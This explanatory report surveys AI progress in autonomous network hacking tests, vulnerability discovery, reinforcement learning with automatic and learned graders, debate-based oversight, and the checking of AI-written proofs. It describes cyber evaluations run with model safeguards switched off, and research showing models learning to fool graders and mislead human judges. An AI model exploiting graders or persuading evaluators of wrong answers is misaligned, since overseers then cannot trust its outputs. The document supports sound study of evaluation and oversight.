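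Twelve successes in 12 runs is strong evidence that the model can do this reliably, though a model with a true success rate of 78% would still do as well about one time in 20. The size of the advance is harder to judge because AISI can't put a number on how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that some news coverage compared passing a test with building it when it compared the model's five hours with the five months AISI needed to build the range. That comparison doesn't show how the model performs relative to a human attacker.

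### What an undefended test can show

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the Zero Energy tests. These safeguards normally make the models refuse or limit help with hacking. Turning them off is the right way to find out what a model can do, but it doesn't show what a member of the public could get the released version to do on a real network.

A setup error also gave the models more access to the company's internal systems at the start than AISI intended, although the models still had no login details. Thesis9 describes this as starting from an assumed break-in. The error weakens any claim that the models could have entered from outside, but it matters less for the comparison with The Last Ones, where the attacker also starts with initial access. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

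The test's most important omission is a security team. Zero Energy ran automated protection software, but no person or AI system investigated alerts or responded to the attack. At a real company, a 15-hour run would give staff time to notice the attack and disconnect the affected machines. The test didn't measure how often they would notice, or whether the models could stay hidden if they had to.

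*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists further differences. AISI had turned off one of Windows' built-in protections because it did not work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked recent months' security updates. The network had no real users and no cloud services, which most organizations now rely on. A smaller network gives an attacker fewer ways in but also less to search.

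The lack of internet access also held the models back, and AISI thinks that a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guide could all improve their results. It therefore calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling". That fairly describes the models' ability in an undefended network, but not in a defended one, where the same model could do much worse.

Researchers could measure the difference by running the same model on the same network with and without a team defending it. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argues that future tests should include active defenders, partly because models may soon solve nearly all the tests that lack them. AISI has said it is working on adding active defenders.

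### Flaws in real software

Tests on practice systems may overstate a model's ability if their designers unintentionally make the weaknesses easier to find than real ones. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, avoids this in its FrontierCyber evaluation by using real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that failed every attempt at Zero Energy. The success rate rose from 14% with Sol to 63% with Astra on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones, and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, Elite.

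These improvements are large but much less dramatic than the jump from no successes to success in every run. As with the mathematics tests, a modest improvement in ability can change a score abruptly, especially when the test is a single network. The difficulty labels assigned by humans are also a poor guide to how hard a challenge will be for a model. Sol succeeded about equally often on easy, medium and hard challenges, and Astra did better on the hard ones than the medium ones.

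One example from ordinary development work is Firefox, Mozilla's web browser, whose code Mozilla's security specialists have examined for many years. Early in 2026, Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 to search the code and sent Mozilla 112 reports in two weeks. According to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026), 22 of the reports described security flaws, and Mozilla rated 14 of those as high severity. Mozilla fixed all 22 in Firefox 148.

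Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that Firefox 150 included fixes for 271 vulnerabilities found with an early version of Mythos Preview, 12 times the number two versions earlier. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low, according to PPC Land's *The Firefox security harness that fixed 271 bugs*. About two-thirds were high severity in both rounds, so the increase did not come from counting more trivial flaws.

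Better models explain only part of the improvement. PPC Land reports that Mozilla's earlier trials with GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 produced too many false alarms to be useful at scale. Mozilla then adopted harnesses that let a model run the browser's code and test whether a suspected flaw occurs, which removes many false alarms before a person sees them. The two rounds may also have differed in how much of the code the models searched and how much computing they used. Running Opus 4.6 through the newer harness on the same version of Firefox could separate these effects.

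AI security reports have clearly improved, whatever the cause. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) says that only a few months earlier, open-source projects knew AI-generated security reports mostly as "unwanted slop" that was easy to produce and slow to disprove. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports similar gains in volume at several organizations that the company has given access to Mythos Preview. They told Anthropic that they were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before.

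So far the gain is mostly in the number of flaws found. PC Gamer's *Defenders finally have a chance to win decisively* quotes Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, as saying that an elite human researcher could have found any of the 271 flaws. But elite researchers are scarce and had not found these flaws, some of which had been in the code for years. Counts like Mozilla's will also become harder to interpret as the software improves. A stronger model might find fewer flaws in Firefox next year because Mozilla has already fixed most of them.

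Security researchers must also judge whether the flaws they find matter. About 90 of the 112 reports from Opus 4.6 concerned bugs with no bearing on security. Mythos Preview still overrates some of its discoveries. In Anthropic's wider search of open-source software, reviewers confirmed that 91% of the flaws it had rated high or critical were real, but that only 62% were that serious. How serious a flaw is depends on who uses the program, what else protects it and what an attacker would gain. AISI's tasks and networks do not test this judgement, because their designers have already chosen the target and decided what counts as success.

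## Does AI improve as fast where no machine can check the answer?

The clearest measurements of AI progress in mathematics and security rely on automatic checks. A computer compares a number with a stored answer, runs a proof through Lean, or records how far a model got into a simulated network. Developers use similar checks to train their models, so AI might be expected to improve fastest at work that a machine can check. The evidence partly supports this. AI's mathematical proofs in ordinary prose lagged behind its numerical answers, but only briefly. Nobody has a good measure of how fast AI is improving at work that even experts find hard to judge.

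### From a check to a training signal

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a model on problems that come with an automatic check. In a widely used version, which the Chinese AI company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the model makes several attempts at the same problem. A checker gives each attempt a reward r, which is 1 if the attempt passes and 0 if it fails. The training program then compares each attempt with the rest of the group:

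A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

The mean and standard deviation are those of the group's rewards, and A is the attempt's "advantage". The program adjusts the model to make attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose two out of eight attempts are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct attempt has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. If six of the eight were correct, each correct attempt would get only +0.58, so the model learns more from a rare success than from a common one. If all eight fail, their rewards are the same and the model learns nothing from the problem. Developers therefore need problems that the model can solve some of the time.

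With an automatic checker, nobody has to explain to the model what a good attempt looks like, so it is easy to train on huge numbers of problems. But the training rewards only what the checker tests. If the checker compares final answers, bad reasoning that happens to reach the right number gets the same reward as good reasoning.

### Graders that a model can fool

No simple program can score a research plan or a proof written in prose. Developers can instead train another model to predict the score an expert would give. The model being graded can then raise its score by being right or by making mistakes the grader doesn't detect.

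When a problem is too hard for the model, all eight of its attempts may be wrong. An automatic checker then scores every attempt zero, and the model learns nothing. If a learned grader instead wrongly passes one persuasive attempt, the mean score is 0.125, the standard deviation is about 0.331, and that attempt gets an advantage of about +2.65. Training therefore reinforces this mistake more strongly than it reinforced either of the correct attempts in the earlier example.

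Errors like this matter most on hard problems. Suppose a grader passes every correct attempt and 5% of wrong ones. If the model is right half the time, about 95% of the attempts that pass are correct. If it is right 1% of the time, only about one in six of the attempts that pass is correct.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton treated one large grader as the truth and trained smaller graders to imitate it. When they optimized a model against a small grader, that grader's scores kept rising, but the large grader's scores rose and then fell. Human judges have a similar weakness. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues trained models using rewards based on human approval, then gave people a few minutes to judge each answer. The models became more convincing but not more accurate, and people's rate of accepting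 wrong answers rose by 24% on reading questions and 18% on programming tasks.

### Wei's claim and the reply to it

In a July 2025 essay, the AI researcher Jason Wei argued that the ease of training AI to solve a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is". He predicted that AI will solve every solvable task that is easy to verify. He considered a task verifiable if people agree on what a good answer is and can check answers quickly, in large numbers and with little error. It also helps if the check can rank answers.

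Nobody has a unit for measuring verifiability, so "proportional" can't be taken literally. The claim also concerns how easily developers can train a model directly on a task, but a model may be good at tasks it never trained on.

The main reply to Wei is that skills learned on checkable problems, such as breaking up a task, noticing a contradiction and abandoning a bad approach, also work when no checker is available. In *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), Petrov and colleagues asked experts to grade models' proofs for that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 25% and the other models scored under 5%, even though the models were already good at contests with numerical answers. That gap was evidence for Wei's view. But four months later, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, with proofs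 in ordinary prose.

This rapid improvement shows that a lack of automatic checks need not hold AI back for long. It doesn't show that the skill carried over by itself, because the companies had also been working on how to train models to write proofs. Alexander Wei of OpenAI (not Jason Wei) said at the time that such progress required going beyond clear-cut, verifiable rewards. By October 2026, GPT-6 Astra was getting seven out of ten First Proof problems right in prose, although referees gave lower marks for exposition and citation.

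### Training a model to grade proofs

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek trained a grader for prose proofs. Experts gave each proof a 1 if it was complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it was sound but had minor errors or gaps, and 0 if it was fatally flawed. The grader earned a higher reward the closer its score was to the expert's. For example, if it gave 1 to a proof that the expert had scored 0.5, it earned 0.5.

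A grader could still give a bad proof the right score while citing a flaw it had invented. The team therefore trained another model to check whether the flaws the grader listed were real. On its scale, the average quality of the grader's criticism rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

The team then used the grader to train a model that writes proofs. That model also scored its own proofs and earned part of its reward for scoring them honestly. As the proofs improved, the grader needed harder examples, and the team eventually replaced the human scores with the combined results of many automatic gradings. The finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Using a large amount of computation, it scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university contest in which the best human score was 90.

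Contest problems are a favourable case, because each has a known solution and mathematicians largely agree on how to mark them. Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, tried a similar approach on open questions. They ran an AI system on 700 Erdős problems listed as open and filtered the answers with a natural-language AI checker, which passed 212. Of the 200 that experts could grade, 137 were fundamentally flawed and 63 were technically correct, but only 13 of those addressed the question Erdős had meant to ask. The filter spared people from reading hundreds of bad answers, but a developer who rewarded everything it passed would mostly have rewarded mistakes. Models have become much stronger since then, so these figures may understate what a current checker can do.

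For subjects such as medical advice, developers use rubrics, which are lists of specific criteria for each question. A model checks which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share it meets. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal and colleagues, 2025) found that this improved results on a health benchmark by up to about 30% compared with basing the reward on a model's single overall rating. That benchmark also uses rubrics, so the experiment is weaker evidence of whether the answers improved in ways that no rubric covered.

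### Debate and critique

Another approach uses AI to help a human judge decide. In a debate, two models argue for opposing answers, and each tries to expose the other's mistakes. This should help if the judge can spot a flaw more easily once a model has pointed it out.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024), AI models debated questions about a story that the judges could not read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one. Weaker AI models acting as judges improved from 48% to 76%. Making the debaters more persuasive also made the judges more accurate, which is encouraging because a more persuasive liar could have misled them more often.

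A judge who hasn't read the story can do little better than guess, so almost any information would help. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023) used a harder comparison, testing debates between people against a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after talking to the adviser.

Reading questions suit debate well, because a debater can prove a point by quoting the story. It is less clear that debate would help someone judge a long proof. When Kenton and colleagues (2024) extended the experiments to mathematics, coding and logic in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, AI judges did better with a debate than with a single adviser, but not consistently better than when they answered on their own.

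A written critique is a simpler kind of help. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese and colleagues (2024) trained a model to critique code written by AI. Evaluators preferred its critiques to those of paid human reviewers in 63% of cases with naturally occurring errors. The model also reported bugs that didn't exist, but people working with it reported fewer of these while catching about as many real bugs as the model did alone.

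These experiments show that a judge can benefit from help from a model that knows more than the judge does. They all used models from 2024 or earlier, and they used questions with known answers so that the researchers could score the judges. They therefore don't show how well debate works on a research question that nobody has answered.

### OpenAI's research tasks

OpenAI's researchers give AI agents a wide range of work, only some of which has an obvious test. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the company's estimates of how often agents finish the work without human intervention. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The odds of success rose almost threefold on the shorter tasks and more than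 threefold on the longer ones. OpenAI points out that some of this may come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate.

The rates also varied greatly by type of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded at an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models and serve them to users.

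Ease of checking doesn't obviously explain this spread. A developer can test serving code by running it, comparing its output with the old version's and measuring its speed. It can be harder to tell whether an agent watching a training run raised the right alarms, because a problem it missed may only show up later. On the simplest reading of Wei's claim, agents should be better at writing serving code than at monitoring training runs.

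Several explanations could reconcile the figures with his claim. Tests of serving code may need a lot of expensive hardware, which would make them slow and hard to run in large numbers. The serving tasks may also be longer. The published figures don't give the length of either type of task. And monitoring may be easy to get right by default. If nothing goes wrong in three-quarters of training runs, an agent that always reports no problems would be right 75% of the time.

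OpenAI's way of measuring success is a bigger problem for testing Wei's claim. In an earlier report, *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether each task had succeeded and left out the tasks whose outcome was uncertain. The November estimates use an updated method, but if they also leave those tasks out, they don't cover the work that is hardest to check. They also give only one period for monitoring and serving code, so they can't show which of the two is improving faster.

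The September report contains other evidence that people still supply much of the judgement. Over the preceding six months, researchers intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. High-level planning made up a tiny part of what the agents wrote.

Researchers OpenAI interviewed for the November report criticized the agents' research judgement, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra discussed in the interviews, but said that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key insights for the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that the human advantage in ideas would last. These interviews are weak evidence about how fast agents are improving, but they suggest that agents are starting to contribute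 ideas as well as carry out tasks with a clear goal.

According to The Rundown AI, METR's November assessment of Anthropic estimated that the company's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast as their historical rate on benchmarks made of clearly defined tasks (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. Research with less clear goals may not have sped up as much.

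### Theoretical physics

Theoretical physics is a useful test because it uses much of the same mathematics that mathematicians study, but fewer of its problems have a precise statement to prove. Anthropic's *Vibe physics* describes problems in theoretical physics as more nebulous than those in mathematics. If AI helps most where checking is easiest, physicists should be slower to benefit than mathematicians.

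Counts of new papers loosely fit the idea that AI improves faster where a machine can check the answer. In *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research*, Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026) compared listings on the preprint server arXiv in the first eight months of 2025 and 2026. Mathematics listings grew by 33.5% and physics listings by 16.5%. Within physics, listings grew by 31% in mathematical physics but by under 3% in experimental nuclear physics. To allow for arXiv's general growth, they also compared mathematics with a weighted average of other fields that had tracked it closely until the end of 2025. In 2026, mathematics listings were 11.9% above that average.

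Nee and colleagues consider this consistent with AI having become reliable enough for routine use where researchers can check its work. But a field can grow for many reasons, and a count of papers doesn't show how many are right. The team repeated the comparison for 14 other fields, and none departed as sharply from its own average. Still, any given field would rank first out of 15 by chance about 7% of the time.

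Physicists often have good checks even without a proof assistant. OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026) concerns an interaction between gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Many physicists had expected the interaction's amplitude, the quantity from which they calculate how likely it is, to be zero. Four physicists worked with OpenAI's models to show that it isn't always zero. GPT-5.2 Pro proposed a general formula for the amplitude, and an internal model proved the formula after running for 12 hours. According to Harvard (2026), the physicists then spent a week breaking down the solution, checking it by hand and writing it up.

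The Lean community (2026) archive quotes the preprint's list of checks. The physicists checked the formula with a standard recursion, which builds the amplitude for many gluons from those for fewer. They also confirmed that the formula obeys several general laws, including one for what happens as a gluon's energy approaches zero. A wrong formula would be unlikely to pass all these tests.

This case therefore shows what AI can do when people choose the question and can test the answer in several ways. Anthropic (2026) noted in a research roundup that the same approach had already worked for gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity, but asked whether it would extend to problems with less algebraic structure. *About the OpenAI Amplitudes Paper, but Not as Much as You'd Like* (2026), a post on the physics blog 4 gravitons, criticized the paper for not explaining how its authors and the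 models reached the result. Physics papers normally leave this out, but the omission makes it hard to judge how much the AI contributed.

More recent work has a similar division of labour. In November 2026 the physicist Nathaniel Craig, a visiting scientist at OpenAI, described a candidate definition of the Standard Model, the main theory of particle physics, on a grid of points instead of continuous space. According to OpenAI's *A step toward defining the Standard Model on a lattice*, GPT-6 Astra helped him turn the idea into a detailed proof. Gusev and Bernal Neira gave their agents more freedom, and in one field the agents proposed laboratory experiments. Nobody has run these experiments yet, so the quality of the proposals is unknown.

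The hardest physics case so far is quantum Yang–Mills theory. Theories of this type describe the strong and weak nuclear forces. Physicists have calculated with them for decades without a proof that the four-dimensional theory exists as a well-defined mathematical object. In October 2026 OpenAI announced such a proof, with code in Lean. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* compares the company's new manuscripts to raw research data and says that OpenAI asked outside experts to organize a review of them.

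Five physicists and mathematicians, chaired by the Nobel laureate David Gross, set out to review OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof. The proof assistant Lean had already checked the steps, so the group began with whether the formal statement matched the intended theorem. Their 3 November update, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), describes a comparison of the definitions in the code with those that physicists and mathematicians normally use. The group hoped to release the Lean proof the following week.

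By 25 November, Douglas and colleagues had found that the formal theorem OpenAI offered as the test of its claim was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory constructed was Yang–Mills theory. They had written stronger tests, which the submission passed. They had also found that the submission did not properly credit the earlier work the construction relies on.

The mathematics was therefore better than OpenAI's own test had shown, and the faults were in the parts that Lean could not check. This is a single case, but it resembles the First Proof results, in which models did better on correctness than on citation, and the security findings, in which a model was usually right that a flaw existed but less reliable about how serious it was.

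The committee had been withholding OpenAI's other material while reviewing it, which caused much controversy. On 25 November it released everything it still held, marking each item as unassessed.

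## How long do people take to check a proof written by AI?

Mathematicians have taken from two weeks to several years to check a major proof. The length of the proof and the number of specialists willing to read it seem to matter more than whether a person or an AI wrote it. Outside mathematicians confirmed OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture within about two weeks of the model producing it. OpenAI released 722 manuscripts at once in October 2026, and finding a similar group of readers for each was much harder.

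### Three famous human proofs

In June 1993, Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. A journal editor divided the 200-page manuscript among six referees. One of them, Nicholas Katz, spent the summer on a single chapter and emailed Wiles whenever he couldn't follow a step. Wiles could answer nearly all the questions, but one exposed a gap in an estimate that the whole proof needed. Wiles and his former student Richard Taylor found a way around it in September 1994, and the corrected proof appeared in May 1995. Katz had found the gap within about two months, so most of the 23 months between announcement and publication went into repairing the proof.

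Twelve referees spent more than four years checking Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. Hales completed the proof in 1998, with about 300 pages of text and a large body of computer calculations. The referees reported that they were 99% certain it was right but could not certify all the calculations. The main paper appeared in 2005, and Hales's team finished a computer-checked proof in 2014.

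Grigori Perelman's proof of the original, three-dimensional Poincaré conjecture was much shorter. He posted three papers in 2002 and 2003 that ran to 68 pages and left many steps for readers to fill in. Three teams spent the next three years filling them in. One team, John Morgan and Gang Tian, needed a book of more than 500 pages to do it.

Few people could have done any of this work. A referee has to know the surrounding theory and then learn the author's new method, and for a difficult proof there may be only a dozen suitable people in the world. They also can't safely stop after checking most of the pages, because a wrong minus sign can make a quantity negative when it must be positive, and everything that follows may then be useless even if the reasoning is logical.

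### Why an AI's mistakes may be harder to find

Referees save time by checking most carefully where human authors tend to go wrong, such as a new and technical step or a passage that suddenly becomes vague. AI-written proofs contain fewer of these hints because the prose is equally fluent when the mathematics is wrong. The mistakes can also be in places where a referee wouldn't normally look, such as citations. In First Proof, OpenAI's model attributed a theorem to Guth's paper that isn't there. Human authors misquote each other too, but a referee doesn't usually expect a cited theorem to be missing altogether.

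Katz could also question the author, who had thought about the proof for years. Someone reading an AI proof can question a model, but it may produce a plausible new argument for a false step. Melanie Matchett Wood, a mathematician at Harvard, expects that it will often be easier for AI to convince people it has a proof than to find a correct one. She thinks mathematicians are not prepared for this.

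These are good reasons to expect slower checking, but they aren't measurements. A fair test would time how long specialists take to find a known mistake in each of a set of human and AI proofs of similar length and difficulty. AI also has an advantage over an author like Perelman, since it can write out as many intermediate steps as a reader wants.

### Two weeks on the unit distance conjecture

OpenAI (2026) gave a general-purpose model a collection of Erdős problems, including the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points can be exactly one unit apart. It did so about two weeks before the announcement on 20 May, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*. Lijie Chen ran the model, and his colleagues Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney verified the proof, according to Computational Complexity's *OpenAI Produces a Counterexample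 to the Erdos Conjecture* (2026).

OpenAI then privately asked outside mathematicians to check it. Nine of them published a simplified proof and their individual comments in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI had approached one of the nine, Daniel Litt, because he knew the number theory involved. He wrote that it "did not take long" to convince himself that the proof was correct.

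The main idea goes back to Erdős, and a small example shows it. The prime 5 splits into two factors, 2 + i and 2 − i, in the complex numbers a + bi where a and b are whole numbers. Dividing the first factor by the second gives (3 + 4i)/5, which is the point (3/5, 4/5), one unit from the origin. Shifting any point in the plane by (3/5, 4/5) therefore gives a second point one unit away from it. When primes split into more factors, the factors can be combined in more ways, which gives more such shifts. The AI's new step was to use an infinite sequence of larger and larger number systems in which a fixed set of primes splits into more and more factors.

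The model's version needed many ordinary primes to split at once. After reading it, Will Sawin realized that a single prime would do if the construction used high powers of its factors. Alon and colleagues use the prime 101 and describe the original argument as "unnecessarily subtle" in retrospect. Their complete proof is only a few pages long, and a reader needs one or two semesters of graduate number theory to follow it.

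Readers had to follow the reasoning because they couldn't test the result on an example. The simplified proof guarantees about n¹⁺ᵋ pairs, where ε is roughly 6 × 10⁻³⁸. A plain square grid already gives about 2n pairs, and the guarantee doesn't exceed this until n has around 10³⁷ digits. Sawin later improved ε to 0.014.

Another of the nine, Victor Wang, thought verification had gone fairly smoothly because the proof was short. He wrote that people might have been less willing to check the details of a somewhat longer one. The problem's fame must have helped too, since few results attract nine prominent mathematicians. Even here, the list of names overstates the checking, because Timothy Gowers, one of the nine, wrote that he lacked the background to assess the proof in detail.

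The outsiders also started from a cleaned-up text. The model generated the mathematics in one go, and people at OpenAI then used Codex, the company's coding agent, to improve the presentation. The two weeks include this work, so they don't measure how quickly someone could check raw output. A later Lean version, described in *Beyond the Library* (2026), is 14,831 lines long and assumes two earlier theorems without proving them.

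Wood believes that if the same experts had spent as much time looking for a counterexample a month earlier as they spent reading and thinking about the AI's solution, they would have found one. If she is right, checking and simplifying the proof took about as much expert effort as discovering it would have. The AI's contribution would still be large, because nobody had a reason to assemble that group until there was a proof to read.

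### OpenAI's October release

OpenAI revised its October release in the days after publication, so the counts depend on the date:

| Date | State of the release |
|---|---|
| 6 October | 722 manuscripts in 372 groups, one for each problem |
| 7 October | Three manuscripts withdrawn, leaving 719 |
| 8 October | More than a dozen others revised |
| 10 October | 14 repairs counted, besides the three withdrawals |

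OpenAI reported that 300 main results among the 719 manuscripts, or 42%, were proved in Lean, according to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), which summarizes reporting by The Verge. OpenAI warned in its release notes, quoted in the index *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

Not every group contains a full solution. According to Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) in *On mass-produced math*, OpenAI claims full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%. That is about 234 claimed full solutions, or 6% of the roughly 4,000 problems OpenAI gave the model.

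The total work of checking the 722 manuscripts is manageable. If two referees each spent a week on every manuscript whose main result had no Lean proof, that would take about 840 weeks, or 17 years of one person's work. Thousands of research mathematicians could share it, and they already post several times as many preprints in a typical month. But most preprints don't claim to settle a famous problem, and most have an author who has checked them. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI's release claims proofs for 90 of the 500 most important open problems on a list ranked by AI. The few people who could judge a result of that kind may have several to check at once.

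The costs of producing and reading the proofs are harder to compare. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that the average result used $100 to $1,000 of computing. At $100 an hour, a specialist's 40-hour week would cost $4,000. If each failed attempt cost as much as a successful one, computing would average about $1,100 to $11,000 per success, so neither producing nor reading the proofs would be clearly cheaper.

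### How much people have confirmed

There seems to be no public count of how many manuscripts an outside specialist has read from start to finish. The 17 withdrawals and repairs by 10 October amount to 2.4% of the release, but this is a lower limit on the share with errors, because people can find mistakes only in papers they have examined. If they had closely examined a tenth of the manuscripts, for example, almost a quarter of those would have been withdrawn or repaired. Leech and colleagues point out that repairs are normal in research mathematics.

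One of the best-checked results concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the primes are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis says that all the nontrivial zeros have real part 1/2. OpenAI's 199-page paper proves the weaker statement that none has a real part above 7/8. The paper came with a Lean proof, and someone outside OpenAI reran the check. To see what the code proves, a reader has to inspect only nine lines, which use the definition of the zeta function from Lean's standard library. Other mathematicians began building on the result within days.

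Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements across the whole release matched the original problems. Checking this can take a while. Even the committee formed to review OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof did not report on this match until 25 November.

### How one mistake spreads

A single sign error affected all three manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew on 7 October. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. A referee who checked every line of either dependent paper could have found nothing wrong and approved a proof that failed.

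Papers by people also build on each other, but usually on theorems that others have refereed and used for years. In OpenAI's release, both a theorem and the results it relies on may be only days old. The most prominent example is Hilbert's tenth problem over the rational numbers, the question of whether an algorithm could decide, for any polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can do this for whole-number solutions, but the version for fractions remained open.

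OpenAI argues in a 62-page manuscript that no algorithm exists for fractions either. The proof relies on two other new results in the release, one about elliptic curves and one about a conjecture of Fontaine and Mazur. Leech and colleagues listed both as unconfirmed on 10 October. If each of the three manuscripts independently had a 90% chance of being sound, the whole proof would have a 0.9³, or about 73%, chance of working. A mistake in any of them would leave the problem open until someone repaired the proof, though the theorem could still be true and the other two papers correct.

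Readers can also use shared dependencies to decide what to check first. Four other papers in the release cite the zeta-function result, so confirming it helps with checking all of them. The two results behind Hilbert's tenth problem are worth checking early for the same reason.

### Reasons not to read the papers

A mathematician who could check one of these papers may decide not to. *'Pure insanity'* describes a release that leaves the work of checking to everyone except OpenAI, and more than three dozen mathematicians called it things like overwhelming and surreal. Checking someone else's proof already brings little credit. Here the credit for a correct theorem would go mainly to a company, and checking a wrong one might take weeks away from the reader's own research.

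TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that some mathematicians doubt they can build on OpenAI's findings without access to the model that produced them. OpenAI released summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results. More than two dozen Fields Medal winners had already signed an open letter warning that the AI industry's rush to solve problems threatened the purpose of mathematical research.

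OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the company consulted an independent advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study before the release, and that it adopted procedures for revisions and citations. But the group had also asked AI developers to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models. OpenAI refused, arguing that such tests help it develop tools for mathematics and other sciences.

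These objections don't show how many people avoided the papers, and TechSpot reported that mathematicians had begun reviewing them by the day after the release. Waiting can also be sensible for someone with no objection. A number theorist who set aside the 199-page zeta-function paper in October would have seen Alpöge and Claude prove the full Riemann hypothesis just over six weeks later.

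## Can computers take over the checking of proofs?

Proof assistants can check very long proofs, but somebody first has to write the proof as code. During 2026 AI became good at this, which is how a 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis could pass its checks in about a day. People still have to make sure the code proves the theorem they care about. For proofs written only in prose, AI reviewers can find mistakes that other models miss, but they can't yet certify that no mistakes remain.

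### How Lean certifies a proof

A theorem in Lean consists of a statement and a proof. Lean treats the statement as a type, much as "whole number" is a type in programming, and the proof as an object of that type. Checking a proof is then similar to checking that a function meant to return a whole number does so, which is a routine task in programming.

Mathematicians and AI systems usually write Lean proofs as commands such as "simplify both sides" or "use induction on n", which Lean expands into a detailed proof for its kernel to check. Because the kernel checks that detailed proof from scratch, a bug in the software that expands the commands can't make a false theorem pass.

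A proof also depends on axioms, the assumptions that the kernel accepts without proof. Mathematicians who use Lean normally allow three. The first makes two statements equal if each implies the other, the second allows choosing an element from any nonempty collection, and the third makes related objects equal once they are grouped together, as 13 and 1 are the same hour on a clock. Someone could cheat by adding a fourth axiom that asserts the theorem. An unfinished proof can also contain the word "sorry" in place of a missing step, which Lean accepts with a warning. A single command lists every axiom a theorem depends on, and the list would include both the added axiom and the "sorry".

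### A proof of the wrong theorem

None of this helps if the statement is wrong. Take the twin prime conjecture, which says that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. In other words, for every number N there is a larger number p such that p and p + 2 are both prime. Suppose an AI system returns this invented example:

```
theorem twin_primes :
    ∀ N : ℕ, ∃ p : ℕ, p > N → (p.Prime ∧ (p + 2).Prime) :=
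  fun N => ⟨0, fun h => absurd h (Nat.not_lt_zero N)⟩
```

The symbols ∀, ∃ and ∧ mean "for every", "there is" and "and", while → means "if … then". The last line is the proof, and the rest is the statement. The statement requires only a number p such that *if* p is larger than N, then p and p + 2 are prime, which is weaker than the conjecture it resembles. Zero works because it is never larger than N, so the "if" never applies and there is nothing left to prove. Changing the arrow to ∧ would turn the statement into the conjecture, and the one-line proof would no longer work.

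Lean's conventions create other traps. Division of whole numbers rounds down, so 1/7 can come out as 0. In an example from *ProofVMM* (2026), a method for auditing Lean proofs, Lean therefore accepts that 12 to the power 1/7 equals 1. Lean also counts 0 as a natural number, so a plausible version of Fermat's Last Theorem shown on the blog Xena is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

The Fermat slip is less dangerous than the one in the invented example. It makes the statement false, so anyone who tries to prove it will fail and may notice the problem. A slip that makes the statement too weak only makes the proof easier, and Lean will not flag it.
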